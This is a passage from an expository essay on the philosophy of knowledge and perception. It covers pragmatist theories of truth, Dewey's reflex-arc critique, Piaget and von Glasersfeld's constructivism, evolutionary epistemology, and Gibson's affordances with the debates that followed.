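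A defender of Peirce can say that the truth is what inquirers *would* have agreed on if they had been in a position to find out. A witness in the Tower in 1483, for example, could have settled the fate of the princes. But what a competent witness would have reported depends on what happened there, so it is hard to see what the inquirers' agreement adds to the event itself in explaining the truth.

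Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, made a similar complaint about James. Russell held that "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" is true if Shakespeare once sat with a pen in his hand and wrote down certain words. On James's view, he thought, only the feelings of present-day critics matter. This is unfair to James, who had discussed events in the planet's early history that nobody will ever know about. James wrote that the nature of such an event determines the only sort of account of it that can be true. Donaldson uses James's metaphysics to reconcile this with the rest of his theory. James held that the world is made of "experience", some of which belongs to nobody. The truth is then the best way of organising all of it, including the parts that no one will ever come across. Donaldson doesn't expect many philosophers today to find this attractive.

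### The child and the candle

John Dewey thought that the older theories of knowledge shared a mistake, which he called the spectator theory of knowledge. They treat the knower as someone who only looks at an object that is already there. Rationalists think the mind looks through reason and empiricists think it looks through the senses, but both treat knowing as a kind of looking.

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey argued that even looking is an action. Psychologists of the time described behaviour as a chain of separate stimuli and responses: a child sees a candle and reaches for it, then the flame burns her and she pulls back her hand. Dewey objected that the first event is an act of looking rather than a sensation of light. The child turns her head and eyes, and how she moves them affects what she sees. Once she starts to reach, her eyes guide her hand, so she has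 to keep looking at the candle. The burn changes what she sees the next time, because she now sees a light that means pain. Dewey therefore preferred to call the process a circuit rather than an arc.

Dewey also uses the example of a loud noise. It is a different experience for someone reading, someone hunting and someone keeping watch alone on a dark night, because each is in the middle of a different activity when they hear it.

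While such a loop runs smoothly, nobody has to separate what is seen from what is done. The child has to separate them once reaching for bright lights has sometimes been fun, sometimes led to food and sometimes burned her. Now she hesitates and, like Peirce's passenger, begins to think because her action has stalled. To decide whether to reach, she has to attend to the light and identify what sort it is.

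In his paper, Dewey analyzes a familiar example rather than reporting an experiment on children. A picture theorist can accept that the child looks actively and that the burn changes what she sees, and still say that she now carries a record of the fact that candles burn. But accepting these points makes it harder to treat perception as the passive reception of an image.

### Did Dewey think that we invent the facts?

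Dewey extended this account to deliberate inquiry in *The Seat of Intellectual Authority*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). He claims that the object of knowledge is the outcome of directed experimental operations and doesn't exist in finished form before them.

Dewey's example is a doctor with a patient, who is at first a problem to solve rather than something already known. She taps his chest and takes his pulse and temperature. She records only what may bear on the illness, and Dewey suggests that philosophers should have called such data "takens" instead of "givens". She uses her medical knowledge to work out what the signs may mean, then looks for others, until she reaches a diagnosis and a treatment. Scientists do the same with experiments, using their ideas to choose the next operation and its results to test those ideas.

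McCarthy rejects each part of a popular caricature of Dewey, in which people make knowledge rather than discover it, nothing they know is general or secure, and no reality exists before inquiry to determine what they can find out. Dewey's statement that "we know what we intentionally construct" makes it easy to conclude that, for him, a doctor creates a disease by diagnosing it.

According to McCarthy, knowing does change something, since the doctor has acted on the patient and can now treat him. But if it was true before she touched him that his chest would sound dull when tapped, her tapping didn't make it true. For Dewey, what we know are connections of this kind, between things we can do and what follows, and they hold whether or not anyone has discovered them. The patient was already ill, and inquiry produces his condition *as understood*, with its signs linked to causes and treatments.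 Dewey says that inquiry rearranges what already existed, and he called the presuppositions of pragmatism "distinctly realistic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* also describes him as a realist. But McCarthy is arguing against other scholars, one of whom holds that inquirers give events attributes they didn't have before.

Russell thought that Dewey was still wrong about truth. In Latinov's example, which builds on one of Russell's, scouts report that the enemy is massing on the left flank, and the general acts on this and wins. The victory doesn't make the report true, since he might have won by luck. But Dewey doesn't have to count every success, because in his account a result confirms an idea if it meets the conditions that the problem sets. The scouts had to find out where the enemy was, and a second patrol would test their report, but the victory doesn't. Even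 so, if McCarthy is right, the second patrol will find the enemy on the left only if the enemy is there.

### Rorty and Price

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty took the attack on the spectator view of knowledge much further, concluding that we should stop thinking of knowledge as representation altogether. In his view, the world causes us to have beliefs, but only other beliefs can justify them, and we justify them to one another in conversation. Beliefs are tools for coping, and there is no further question of whether they mirror anything. Donaldson reports that Rorty took James to be saying that truth has no essence. On this reading, James's remark that the true is what is good in the way of belief no more states the essence of truth than "aspirin is good for headaches" states the essence of aspirin.

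Rorty presented this as the position that James and Dewey had reached long before anyone else. But both kept more of the picture view of knowledge than he did. James still allowed that ideas can copy things, and he insisted that truth is a relation between an idea and something outside it. Burke's *(Anti)Realist Implications of a Pragmatist Dual-Process Active-Externalist Theory of Experience* offers a version of Dewey's theory in which theories still represent facts. In this version, theorising and perceiving are both ways of dealing with our surroundings, and a theory represents the facts when what we do in theorising corresponds to what we meet in perceiving. We can compare the two because neither is confined to the head.

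The philosopher Huw Price shares Rorty's suspicion of the idea that knowledge mirrors the world, but thinks that the word "representation" covers two useful notions that we should keep separate. In one sense, a representation tracks the environment. The charge gauge in the carrier's van represents the state of the battery because it is supposed to rise and fall with the charge. In the other sense, something is a representation because of its part in inference. The statement "It would be unfair to make the Denham customers wait again" is a representation in this sense because the carrier can give reasons for it, deny it and draw conclusions from it. We don't have to look for an unfairness in the environment that the statement tracks.

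Price thinks the picture account goes wrong by assuming that whatever works as a statement must also track something. On that assumption, we have to find something in the world for moral claims, mathematics and talk of what might have happened to track. If a sentence can work as a statement without tracking anything, these statements can be meaningful, and we can reason with them, without their being pictures of anything.

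Price's distinction can account for maps, which Rorty's view makes hard to explain. The carrier uses "Corley is 15 km from Barton" in her reasoning, and the statement also tracks the road. If she has the distance wrong, the tracking has failed, even if all her inferences are faultless. Price thinks philosophers can tell whether a statement tracks anything only by looking at how people use statements of that kind and what they use them for, not from its form.

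## Constructivism: knowledge as what fits experience

The pragmatists discussed people who already have beliefs, like the lost man who thinks a cow-path leads to a house. Jean Piaget asked how children come to have beliefs, and he thought the answer would help show what knowledge is. Many philosophers objected that the history of an idea has no bearing on whether it is valid. In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) answered that scientific knowledge never stops changing, so it has no finished state for philosophers to analyse apart from its history. He left it to physicists and logicians to say which of two theories is better, and to psychologists to explain how people get from the worse one to the better one.

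### Ten pebbles

Piaget distinguished two aspects of thinking. Figurative thought imitates a state of things at one moment, and includes perception, imitation and mental images. Operative thought deals with how one state turns into another. It begins with physical actions and develops into what Piaget called operations, which are actions that a person can carry out and undo in thought. Suppose a child watches a cook roll a ball of dough into a long sausage. In the child's mental image, the sausage is longer than the ball, so she may decide that there is now more dough. If she can roll the sausage back into a ball in her mind, she can work out that the amount is the same. Piaget held that we understand any state only as the result of some transformations or the starting point of others, so figurative thought always depends on operative thought.

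On this view, knowing an object means acting on it and building systems of transformations that one could carry out on it. Piaget rejected the idea that knowledge copies reality, partly because nobody could check the copy without already knowing the original.

Piaget's best example came from a friend who became a mathematician. As a small boy, the friend laid some pebbles in a row, counted them from left to right and got ten. He counted them from right to left and was astonished to get ten again. Then he put them in a circle and counted round it in both directions, and there were still ten. He had discovered that a sum doesn't depend on the order of counting. The pebbles had to stay separate for this to work, since drops of water would have run together. But the pebbles had no order until the boy arranged them, and no sum until he counted them as one collection. Piaget concluded that the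 boy had learned something about arranging and counting rather than about pebbles.

A child who picks things up and finds that the bigger ones are usually heavier is learning about the things themselves. Piaget calls this simple abstraction. In what he calls reflective abstraction, the child draws instead on how he coordinates his own actions, for example by joining them together, putting them in order or pairing them off. Piaget thought that logic and mathematics have their roots in this coordination, and not in language alone.

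The account helps to explain how the boy could be sure. Ten pebbles can be counted in 3,628,800 different orders, and he had tried only a few. That would be poor evidence if he had been testing pebbles. But anyone who sees that counting means touching each pebble exactly once can see that the order makes no difference. A picture theorist may say that the boy still learned the fact that a collection has the same number of members however one counts it, and that his belief is true because collections are like that.

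Piaget himself still held that knowledge resembles reality. He says that the systems we build are "more or less isomorphic" to transformations in reality. An isomorphism is a strict likeness of structure, in which the parts correspond one to one. What the child does in her head with the dough corresponds to what the cook could do with it on the table. Piaget denies that such systems are copies, because we construct them as possible models and then choose among them with the help of experience. A picture theorist can agree that people invent their models, as long as the models they keep have the structure of the things they model.

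### Paint and keys

The psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld wanted to remove this remaining likeness, and he called the result radical constructivism. In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, he wrote that Piaget sometimes still seemed to long for an independent reality that knowledge could correspond to.

Von Glasersfeld contrasts two relations, match and fit. Someone who repairs a wall looks for paint that matches the colour already there, and most philosophers have wanted knowledge to match reality in the same way. Von Glasersfeld counts a homomorphism as a match too, so the match need not be a visible resemblance. A key fits a lock if it opens it, and burglars know that keys of many other shapes will open the same lock. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb (1983), in *Knowledge as Environmental Fit*, add that a burglar may get in with a paper clip, a hairpin or a credit card. They conclude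 that fit is a capacity of the key and not a property of the lock.

Von Glasersfeld replaces truth with viability. In *Why Constructivism Must be Radical* (1998), he calls an action, concept or theory viable as long as it helps someone carry out a task or reach a goal. If two theories are both viable, we may prefer the simpler or more elegant one, but we have no grounds for calling it true. He mentions that physicists use both a wave model and a particle model of light, although the two are incompatible.

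Riegler and Quale, in *Can Radical Constructivism Become a Mainstream Endeavor?*, sum up the position in two principles. People actively construct their knowledge instead of receiving it, and they do so to organise their own experience, not to discover a reality beyond it. Nearly everyone who calls themselves a constructivist accepts the first, but far fewer accept the second. Teachers can act on the first without accepting the second. If a child gets a sum wrong, von Glasersfeld wants the teacher to ask how the child reached the answer, because it made sense to the child, who will often spot the mistake while explaining. A teacher who believes that sums have true answers can do this just as well.

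The second principle rests on an old sceptical argument that we can check what we perceive only by perceiving again. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb compare this to working out how much a telescope magnifies when we have no other way to see or measure what it shows.

Von Glasersfeld argues that we can't know a ready-made world, and he takes his account of what we can know from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote in 1710 that *verum ipsum factum*, the true is the same as the made. For Vico, we know a thing when we know what its parts are and how they came together. God made the world and so knows it, but we know only what we have made ourselves. The maxim fits the boy with the pebbles, who did the arranging and counting himself, much better than it fits the child who compares weights. Piaget allowed that she learns from the things themselves, whereas von Glasersfeld applies the maxim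 to all rational knowledge.

He concludes that we meet the real world only where our constructions break down. Even then we get no picture of it, because we have to describe the breakdown in the same concepts we used to build whatever failed. He imagines a bricklayer who builds only with bricks and finds that he needs an arch over every door and window. The bricklayer would be mistaken to take this for a law of the world, because the constraint came with his choice of bricks. But the bricklayer has still learned something true about bricks. He didn't choose the fact that a row of loose bricks won't stay up across a gap, and he could have found it out only by trying it or by hearing from someone who had.

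### Fins and water

Von Glasersfeld supports the comparison with keys with an argument from natural selection. The environment kills off organisms that can't live in it, but it doesn't shape those that can, because their form comes from accidental variation. He concludes that the environment can explain extinction but never survival. A species' survival shows only that it has not yet exceeded the environment's limits. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb say that the species is one of "an unlimited number of possibilities" that would have been viable. They think ideas are related to experience in the same way.

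Evolutionary epistemologists, who study knowledge as a product of evolution, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the zoologist Konrad Lorenz agrees that each of us is born with Kant's forms of space, time and causation, but he holds that our ancestors acquired them by natural selection. He compares them to a horse's hoof, which suits the steppe before the foal is born, and a fish's fin, which suits the water before the fish hatches. Nobody supposes that the fin gives the water its properties. He concludes that the world as we experience it is a simplified model of the real one, like a newspaper photograph printed in coarse dots, which looks right at a glance but not under a magnifying glass. Our ideas of space and causation break down in the same way when physicists apply them inside the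 atom.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists make bold guesses and eliminate the bad ones by experiment, so a theory's long survival counts as tentative support for it. The psychologist Donald Campbell took it as a hypothesis that an external world exists, and held that our knowledge of it is always indirect and never corresponds to it completely. Like von Glasersfeld, both held that selection does not put knowledge into us from outside. Peter Munz went further and regarded a fish as a theory of water, which stands for as long as the fish survives.

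In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, von Glasersfeld (1991) objects that Lorenz treats the theory of evolution as a description of reality itself and then uses it to show that our other ideas describe reality. The objection is fair if Lorenz hoped to refute someone who doubts everything. But von Glasersfeld also relies on the theory of evolution, if only as an analogy, and within that theory Lorenz has good evidence. Fins evolved separately in fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals, cephalopods and several other groups, because few shapes work well for swimming and selection removed many of the others. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if survival depended on nothing in particular about the surroundings. Someone who dug up an unknown animal with fins could reasonably infer that it had lived in water.

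A fin carries information about water, as Flint's orbiting rocks carry information about the Earth, but it doesn't resemble water and isn't a picture of it. Even if our ideas suit the world, then, Lorenz needs a further argument to show that they resemble it. Formal models of whether evolution favours true perception bear on that step. In a paper published after his death, Campbell himself gave up treating adaptations as knowledge. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that organisms partly make the surroundings they adapt to, as beavers do when they dam a stream. That makes it harder to infer the environment from the animal, but we can still learn something about ponds from a beaver's body.

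### What a working key tells the burglar

Contrary to the claim that fit tells us nothing about the lock, knowing that a key fits can narrow down which lock it is. Suppose there are 100,000 possible locks, all equally common, and a key that opens 100 of them. A burglar tries the key on a door he knows nothing about. If it turns, only 100 locks remain possible, and his chance of guessing the right one rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose he has a second key that also opens 100 locks, only five of which the first key opens. If that key turns too, only five locks remain possible.

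Von Glasersfeld is right that many other keys would have opened the same door, but what the burglar learns about the lock depends on how many locks his own key would open. Suppose there are 100,000 locks and a million keys, and each key opens 100 locks. An average lock then opens to 1,000 different keys, but whichever of them the burglar used, he would have ruled out 99,900 locks. If he used a skeleton key that opens 99,000 of the locks, he would learn very little when it worked.

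The same figures count against the idea that we meet the world only in our failures. If the burglar's first key doesn't turn, he rules out 100 locks and has 99,900 left, whereas success would have left only 100. Failure is more informative only when the key opens more than half of the locks. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse to the minute is like the first key because few possible outcomes would fit it, while a fortune-teller's prediction of a change in your life is like the skeleton key.

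A constructivist will answer that this burglar knows things about locks that we cannot know about reality. He has a list of possible locks and knows which keys open which, and he can have learned this only from earlier experience. Lock and key both lie within his experience. Von Glasersfeld says that a key's success depends solely on whether it opens the way to a goal, and that our goals lie within experience too. He and Cobb regard reality beyond experience as a black box that nobody can ever look into, so nobody has a list of possible realities and the ideas that would work in each.

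This answer protects the claim about reality beyond experience. Without such a list, about all we can conclude from an idea's success is that reality allows it to work. But the answer weakens the contrast between match and fit. If the lock lies within experience, the burglar does learn about it, and a locksmith could take it apart and draw a diagram that matches the arrangement of its pins. The carrier's strip and her road also lie within experience, and the strip matches the road in order and distance. Most of what picture theorists say about maps, towns and rats' brains concerns matches of this kind. Von Glasersfeld's argument threatens only the view that knowledge resembles things as they are apart from any possible experience, and Kant had already denied that we could know such things.

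Von Glasersfeld also has trouble staying neutral about external reality. In *Functional Fit and the Instrumental Character of Knowledge*, Khanjanian Mian-Poshte (2024) asks whether a theory that takes no position on external reality may speak of limits on what we can construct. The reply, drawn from von Glasersfeld, is that we notice the limits but can't say whether an independent world imposes them. Yet von Glasersfeld and Cobb describe a successful method as adapted to the constraints of "unknowable ontic reality", where "ontic" means existing apart from our knowledge, and they say that without some relation to reality knowledge would be an unconstrained fiction. If reality does constrain us, whether an idea fits depends partly on reality, and an idea that works excludes at least those realities in which it would have failed, however little we can say about them.

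### Friends in the snow

Critics have often accused radical constructivists of solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own mind. Von Glasersfeld replies that he has never denied that a world exists beyond experience, only that we can know it. He says his theory concerns knowing, not being. He and Cobb add that we all know too well that the world we live in is seldom the one we would like.

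Constructivism still has to explain the role of other people. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb describe someone who looks out of the window and sees a dark patch on the lawn. If it has gone the next time she looks, she blames tired eyes. She takes it more seriously if she sees it every time, and still more if she goes out and feels something sticky and wet. If her husband sees it too, she is sure that it exists. But on this theory, she has also constructed her husband. As a child, she may have put a bright beetle among her marbles, seen it crawl away, and learned to treat some things as able to move by themselves. Later she found that she could deal with some of these things only by attributing to them perceptions and plans like her own, and she came to think of them as other people.

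Her husband's agreement therefore can't show that the patch exists independently of her. It shows that her idea works a second time, in her account of how somebody else sees things. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb call an idea objective if it passes this test as well as the first. In an example from von Glasersfeld's later paper, a man has arranged to meet a friend, and heavy snow falls overnight. He knows that the longer road is quicker in snow and predicts that his friend will take it. If the friend takes it for that reason, the man's belief about the roads will seem much more like a fact independent of them both.

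This test can fail, since the friend might have come the other way. David Johnson, in a paper that Riegler and Quale summarise, objects that constructivists can't appeal to other people without assuming that those people are real. Riegler and Quale reply that publishing a paper and reading the responses can enlarge a scientist's own experience. That explains why it is worth talking to other people, but it doesn't answer Russell's objection to James about a man alone in the universe. If such a man's imaginary friends always did as he predicted, his beliefs would pass the second test as easily as the first, and von Glasersfeld would have to call them objective. Von Glasersfeld can say that whether the friends really exist is a question about being, on which his theory takes no side. This position is consistent and isn't solipsism, but a solipsist could accept all of it.

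### Better and worse keys

Critics also argue that if we can't call any idea true, then any idea is as good as any other. Von Glasersfeld denies that this follows. He says that some ideas fail regardless of what we want, and that although a problem always has more than one solution, we can prefer solutions that are quicker, more economical or more widely useful.

This answers the objection that anything goes, but it makes every comparison depend on somebody's goals. For a driver who never stops at Corley, a strip that puts it in the wrong place is as viable as the correct one. Von Glasersfeld can say that the strip would fail a driver who had to stop there to charge. But then, like James, he is counting what would happen as well as what has happened, and what would happen depends on where Corley is.

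Some critics ask whether radical constructivism is itself true. Von Glasersfeld answers that he offers it as a useful model of knowing, and that he would contradict himself if he claimed that it alone was right. But he and Cobb call the sceptical argument he starts from irrefutable, and they say that nobody can ever compare a statement with reality. If that claim is only a useful way to think, a picture theorist who finds another way more useful has no reason to accept it. If it is a correct account of what human beings can and can't do, von Glasersfeld is claiming to know something about knowers that is true whether or not anyone finds it useful.

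## Affordances and enactive cognition

Von Glasersfeld's sceptical argument assumes that perceiving gives us experiences, which we would then have to compare with whatever lies behind them. The American psychologist James J. Gibson rejected that assumption in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book (1979). He thought that an animal perceives its surroundings by moving about and looking, without first receiving sensations and assembling them into an inner copy. This makes him a realist, since he held that a street exists before anyone sees it, but one who thought that we see the street itself and not a mental picture of it.

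### Information in the light

Light bounces between the surfaces of a street until it reaches every point in the air from all directions. At each point, the light from a postbox differs from the light from the wall behind it, so the light has a pattern that depends on how the surfaces are arranged. A camera on a tripod records the pattern at one point, but a person walks and turns her head, and the pattern changes in an orderly way. If she steps to the left, the postbox uncovers a strip of wall on one side and covers a strip on the other. Stepping back to the right reverses the change. Gibson calls whatever stays constant through such changes an invariant, and he thinks perceiving consists in picking up invariants.

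Some simple geometry shows how much a moving pattern can contain. Suppose the postbox is half a metre wide and 10 metres away, and the woman walks towards it at one metre per second. The angle it fills at her eye, measured in radians, is roughly its width *w* divided by its distance *d*, which comes to 0.05. If her speed is *v*, this angle grows at a rate of *wv/d²*, which comes to 0.005 per second. When we divide the angle by its rate of growth, the width drops out:

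(*w/d*) ÷ (*wv/d²*) = *d/v* = 10 seconds.

This is the time left before she walks into the postbox, which is what she needs to know to avoid it. The angle and its growth determine this time, but not how wide the box is, how far away it is or how fast she is walking, since a box twice as wide and twice as far away would look the same if she walked twice as fast. Gibson describes a version of this growth, the explosive expansion of a surface's visible texture just before a collision, and calls it looming.

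### What a ledge offers

Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. Firm, level ground affords standing for a person, while the surface of a pond affords it for a water bug but not for a person. A five-inch cube affords grasping, but a ten-inch cube doesn't, because a hand can't span it. A knee-high ledge affords sitting, so the same ledge may be a seat for an adult but not for a small child.

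An affordance therefore depends on the animal as well as the thing, and Gibson thinks that neither "objective" nor "subjective" is the right word for it. But it doesn't depend on what the animal wants at the moment. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites us to post a letter only when we have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters all the time, to people who write letters in a community with a postal system. Likewise, an apple still affords eating to someone who has just had lunch. Affordances are facts about usefulness that don't depend on anyone's satisfaction, and the pragmatists had trouble explaining how there could be such facts.

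Gibson's boldest claim is that we see affordances without having to work them out. Most psychologists supposed that we first see a thing's shape, size and colour, and then add a meaning from memory. Gibson argued that if the light contains enough information for a person to see that a surface is level, rigid and at her knee height, it contains enough for her to see that she can sit on it. She doesn't need to recognise it as a chair or know a word for it. Similarly, a stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and seeing these uses doesn't depend on what she calls it.

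### Warren's stairs

William Warren published the first experiments on affordances in *Perceiving affordances* (1984). In three experiments on climbing stairs, he varied the height of the step relative to the length of the climber's legs. In the first, short and tall people judged which stairs they could climb. The tall people accepted higher steps, but the highest step each group accepted was about 0.88 times their leg length, as a mechanical model of the climbing body had predicted. According to *Climbability*, Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height.

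Someone who is 170 cm tall standing and 90 cm sitting has a leg length of 80 cm, so the highest step she can climb is 0.88 × 80, or about 70 cm. For someone with a leg length of 95 cm, the limit is about 84 cm. The second person can climb a 75 cm step and the first cannot, which nobody could discover by measuring only the step.

Warren also measured how much energy people used to climb steps of different heights. They used the least energy when the step was about a quarter of their leg length, and people who picked the stairs that looked most comfortable chose almost exactly that ratio. For our two climbers, that ratio gives steps of about 20 and 24 cm.

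These results show that people see stairs in proportion to their own bodies, but not how they do it. A picture theorist can say that each climber remembers how long her legs are, estimates the height of the step and compares the two. Gibsonians have a rival explanation that needs neither length. On level ground, the horizon is always at the height of the observer's eyes. If the shorter climber's eyes are 160 cm up, a 70 cm step reaches 44% of the way from the ground at its foot to the horizon, whether it is two metres away or twenty. So she could use this proportion in the light reaching her eyes to tell which steps are too high, without knowing their height or distance. The psychologist Leonard Mark tested this kind of explanation in 1987 by giving people 10 cm blocks to wear on their feet, which raised their eyes and lengthened their legs. Their judgements of what they could climb or sit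 on soon adjusted. That fits the Gibsonian explanation, but someone who remembered her leg length could also update that memory.

The figure of 0.88 is also less of a natural boundary than it looks. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define such limits in very different ways. Some look for the smallest doorway a person can get through, which is a limit on what people can do. Others look for the highest barrier that makes people duck, which depends on what they choose to do. For older people, researchers had to add strength and flexibility to the model of climbing. When researchers compared children, young adults and older adults, they found that a different measure was the same for all three groups. This was an angle that depends on the height of the step and how far the feet are from its edge when the climber begins to step up.

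### A property of the stairs, or a relation?

Gibson sometimes wrote as if an affordance belonged to the thing and sometimes as if it held between the thing and the animal, and his followers have disagreed about which view is right. The psychologist Michael Turvey and his colleagues treat an affordance as a disposition of the thing, like the fragility of a pane of glass. The glass is fragile even when intact, because it would break if struck. Stairs are climbable in the same way, but their disposition must be matched by the animal's ability to climb, which Turvey's group calls an "effectivity". When the two come together in the right conditions, the animal climbs.

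In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), Thomas Stoffregen objects that this definition is hard to reconcile with the claim that animals perceive affordances directly. If climbability belongs to the stairs, someone who sees it has learned about the stairs, and she would still have to combine this with what she knows about her legs. Stoffregen instead assigns affordances to the system that the animal and its environment form together. The comparison with glass is also awkward, because a fragile pane breaks whenever something hits it hard enough, while a person who can climb the stairs may stay at the bottom.

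Anthony Chemero defines an affordance as a relation between a feature of the environment and an ability of the animal. "Climbable" is then a relation, like "taller than", rather than a property of the object alone, like "fragile". Chemero's followers tie affordances to the abilities of a kind of animal or a community, not to whoever is nearby, so stairs remain climbable when everyone has gone home. Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) take this view in *Cultural Affordances*. They point out that nuts and rocks afford cracking only to chimpanzees already equipped to crack nuts, so an animal can acquire new affordances by learning a skill while its surroundings stay the same.

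Warren's results fit both definitions, because the ratio of step height to leg length can describe either a disposition relative to a body or a relation. Researchers were still comparing the two definitions in *Ecological Psychology* in November 2025. Both sides agree that affordances are real, that they involve the animal's body, and that the animal can perceive them without a picture of them, and these are the points that matter for the question of what knowledge is.

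### How do people see a shoe?

In *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that Gibson renamed the problem of perception without solving it. They ask how people see that something is a shoe. If Gibson places no limit on what perceivers can pick up, he can answer that all shoes share the property of being a shoe and that people pick up this property. The art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking, and Gibson could explain this in the same way, by saying that Berenson picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

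Gibson's theory therefore needs a limit on which properties we perceive directly, and Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several on his behalf. The most promising allows only properties that laws of nature connect with patterns in the light. Such laws exist for the slant and texture of a surface, but there is no law about how edible things as such reflect light, since a plaster cake can reflect it exactly as a real one does. Under this limit, we directly perceive slant and texture but not most affordances. The natural conclusion is that we infer from a cake's shape and colour that it is edible, as most psychologists already believed.

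Fodor and Pylyshyn raise a deeper problem about information. They argue that Gibson can only mean by "information" that the light is correlated with its sources. The frequency of light can affect an eye, but its correlation with a certain colour of surface cannot. A perceiver might therefore pick up a pattern and learn nothing from it, because she doesn't know what it is correlated with. In their view, she has to represent the correlation and draw a conclusion from it.

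Fodor and Pylyshyn also ask about mistakes, such as when a bird flies into a window or a man eats something that only looked edible. If directly perceiving that something is edible implies that it is edible, then the man did something else, and they argue that Gibson hasn't said what. Gibson says that a perceiver picks up information when he perceives correctly and misinformation when he doesn't, as when someone walks into a closed glass door because the light is just as it would be if the doorway were open. Fodor and Pylyshyn find it inconceivable that correct perception and misperception could depend on different kinds of mechanism. On the inferential account, both depend on the same kind of inference from how a thing looks to what it is, which can turn out right or wrong.

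The objection about correlation applies even to the geometry of the postbox. The angle divided by its rate of growth gives the time to contact only if the box isn't itself getting bigger. A balloon inflating on the far side of a room would produce the same pattern in the light without coming any closer. Fodor and Pylyshyn credit Gibson with persuading psychologists, whose earlier theories had started from a still image on the retina, to look at patterns spread over space and time. Shimon Ullman had proved, for example, that a moving view of an object can fix its three-dimensional shape, provided that the object is rigid. But Fodor and Pylyshyn think that perception still involves inference, and that such proofs explain why our inferences are reliable.

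### The snail and the tide

Turvey and three colleagues replied in the same year. They began with the two sides' different aims for a theory of perception. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain how people come to believe that something is a shoe or that a horseman is the Lone Ranger, while Gibson wanted to explain how animals run, land and build. Nobody thinks that an image of the ground comes between a running animal's feet and the earth, and Turvey's group thinks that seeing the ground in order to run on it can be just as direct. They accept that people also make inferences, but they want to keep the word "perception" for what happens by natural law.

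They then argued that their critics faced the problem themselves. An inference needs a hypothesis. If a creature's senses give it information only about light, and it has to infer that there is an obstacle in front of it, it must already have the idea of an obstacle. It can't have acquired that idea by inference, because that earlier inference would have required the idea too.

Their example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on the shore. At low tide it moves around among the stems, which are barriers to it. When the advancing tide touches it, it finds the nearest stem by sight and climbs it. A stem that was a barrier is now something to climb. On the inferential account, it seems, the snail must have one inner symbol for "barrier" and another for "climbable", and must form beliefs about which stems are which.

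Few people will want to credit a snail with all that, so the example weakens the claim that inference is the only conceivable way to get from light to surroundings. Natural selection can produce a snail that, when water touches it, climbs what looks like a stem, just as it produced the cricket that escapes when its nerve cell fires. Both animals use a correlation without knowing about it. But selection can also supply the ideas that inference needs to get started, so the argument about hypotheses doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. And if, as the reply holds, seeing a shoe as a shoe is a matter of judgement and not perception, Gibson's theory leaves out much of what we ordinarily call seeing, including seeing a postbox as a postbox, which was one of his own examples.

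Gibsonians also reply that a perceiver can usually look again. By moving his head, the man who walked into the glass door could have found a bit of dirt or a highlight that revealed it. Favela and Chemero argue that illusions stop being a problem for this kind of realism once we consider how creatures engage with affordances over time. This is a good account of how people correct their mistakes, but it does less to explain what makes the first glance a mistake if perceiving doesn't represent anything.

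### Bringing forth a world

Gibson kept the older idea that the world comes first and the perceiver then finds out about it. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch rejected this idea in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding book of enactivism. They proposed that a mind and its world arise together from the history of what a living thing does. According to Gefter's *Enaction for QBists* (2024), an introduction for a group of quantum physicists, they rejected three assumptions: that we live in a world with particular properties, that we recover those properties by representing them inside us, and that a separate "we" does this.

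Colour is one of Varela, Thompson and Rosch's main examples. Bees can see ultraviolet light, which people can't, and many flowers have ultraviolet markings. The markings and the bees' ability to detect them developed together over a long time, because flowers that attracted bees spread their pollen and bees that found flowers ate well. Varela, Thompson and Rosch conclude that a species specifies its own domain of problems. The problem of finding the right flower exists for bees because of what bees have become, and it did not exist in the world before them.

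Enactivists trace this back to the simplest living things. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana called such self-making "autopoiesis". The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo points out that this involves a conflict, because the cell has to let in matter and energy to keep making itself but keep the outside out to remain a distinct thing. It must therefore open and close at the right times, so some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium that swims towards more sugar is already, in the enactivists' phrase, making sense of its surroundings. Sugar is food only because some creatures need it, although it would still be a molecule if nothing were alive.

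On this view, the brain helps the body keep such loops of sensing and moving going, and does not contain a model of the outside world. Thompson compares looking for the mind in the brain to looking for flight in a wing. Gefter also concludes that a computer program without a body can't think, perceive or understand, and that building it into a robot wouldn't help, since a robot doesn't make itself. But this conclusion follows almost directly from defining cognition as something self-making things do. Someone who defines it by the problems a system can solve will not be persuaded, and the bacterium doesn't help decide between the definitions.

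### Seeing as a skill

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë applied a related idea to vision. They held that to see is to have mastered how one's sensations change as one moves. For example, as a woman lowers her head towards a dinner plate, its outline flattens into a narrower ellipse. On their theory, she sees that the plate is round because she is ready for that kind of change, even if she can't describe it, just as a cyclist can balance without being able to describe how. Hearing differs from seeing, on this view, because sensations change with movement according to different rules. When she moves her eyes, the whole image slides across her retina, and when she shuts them, she stops seeing but can still hear.

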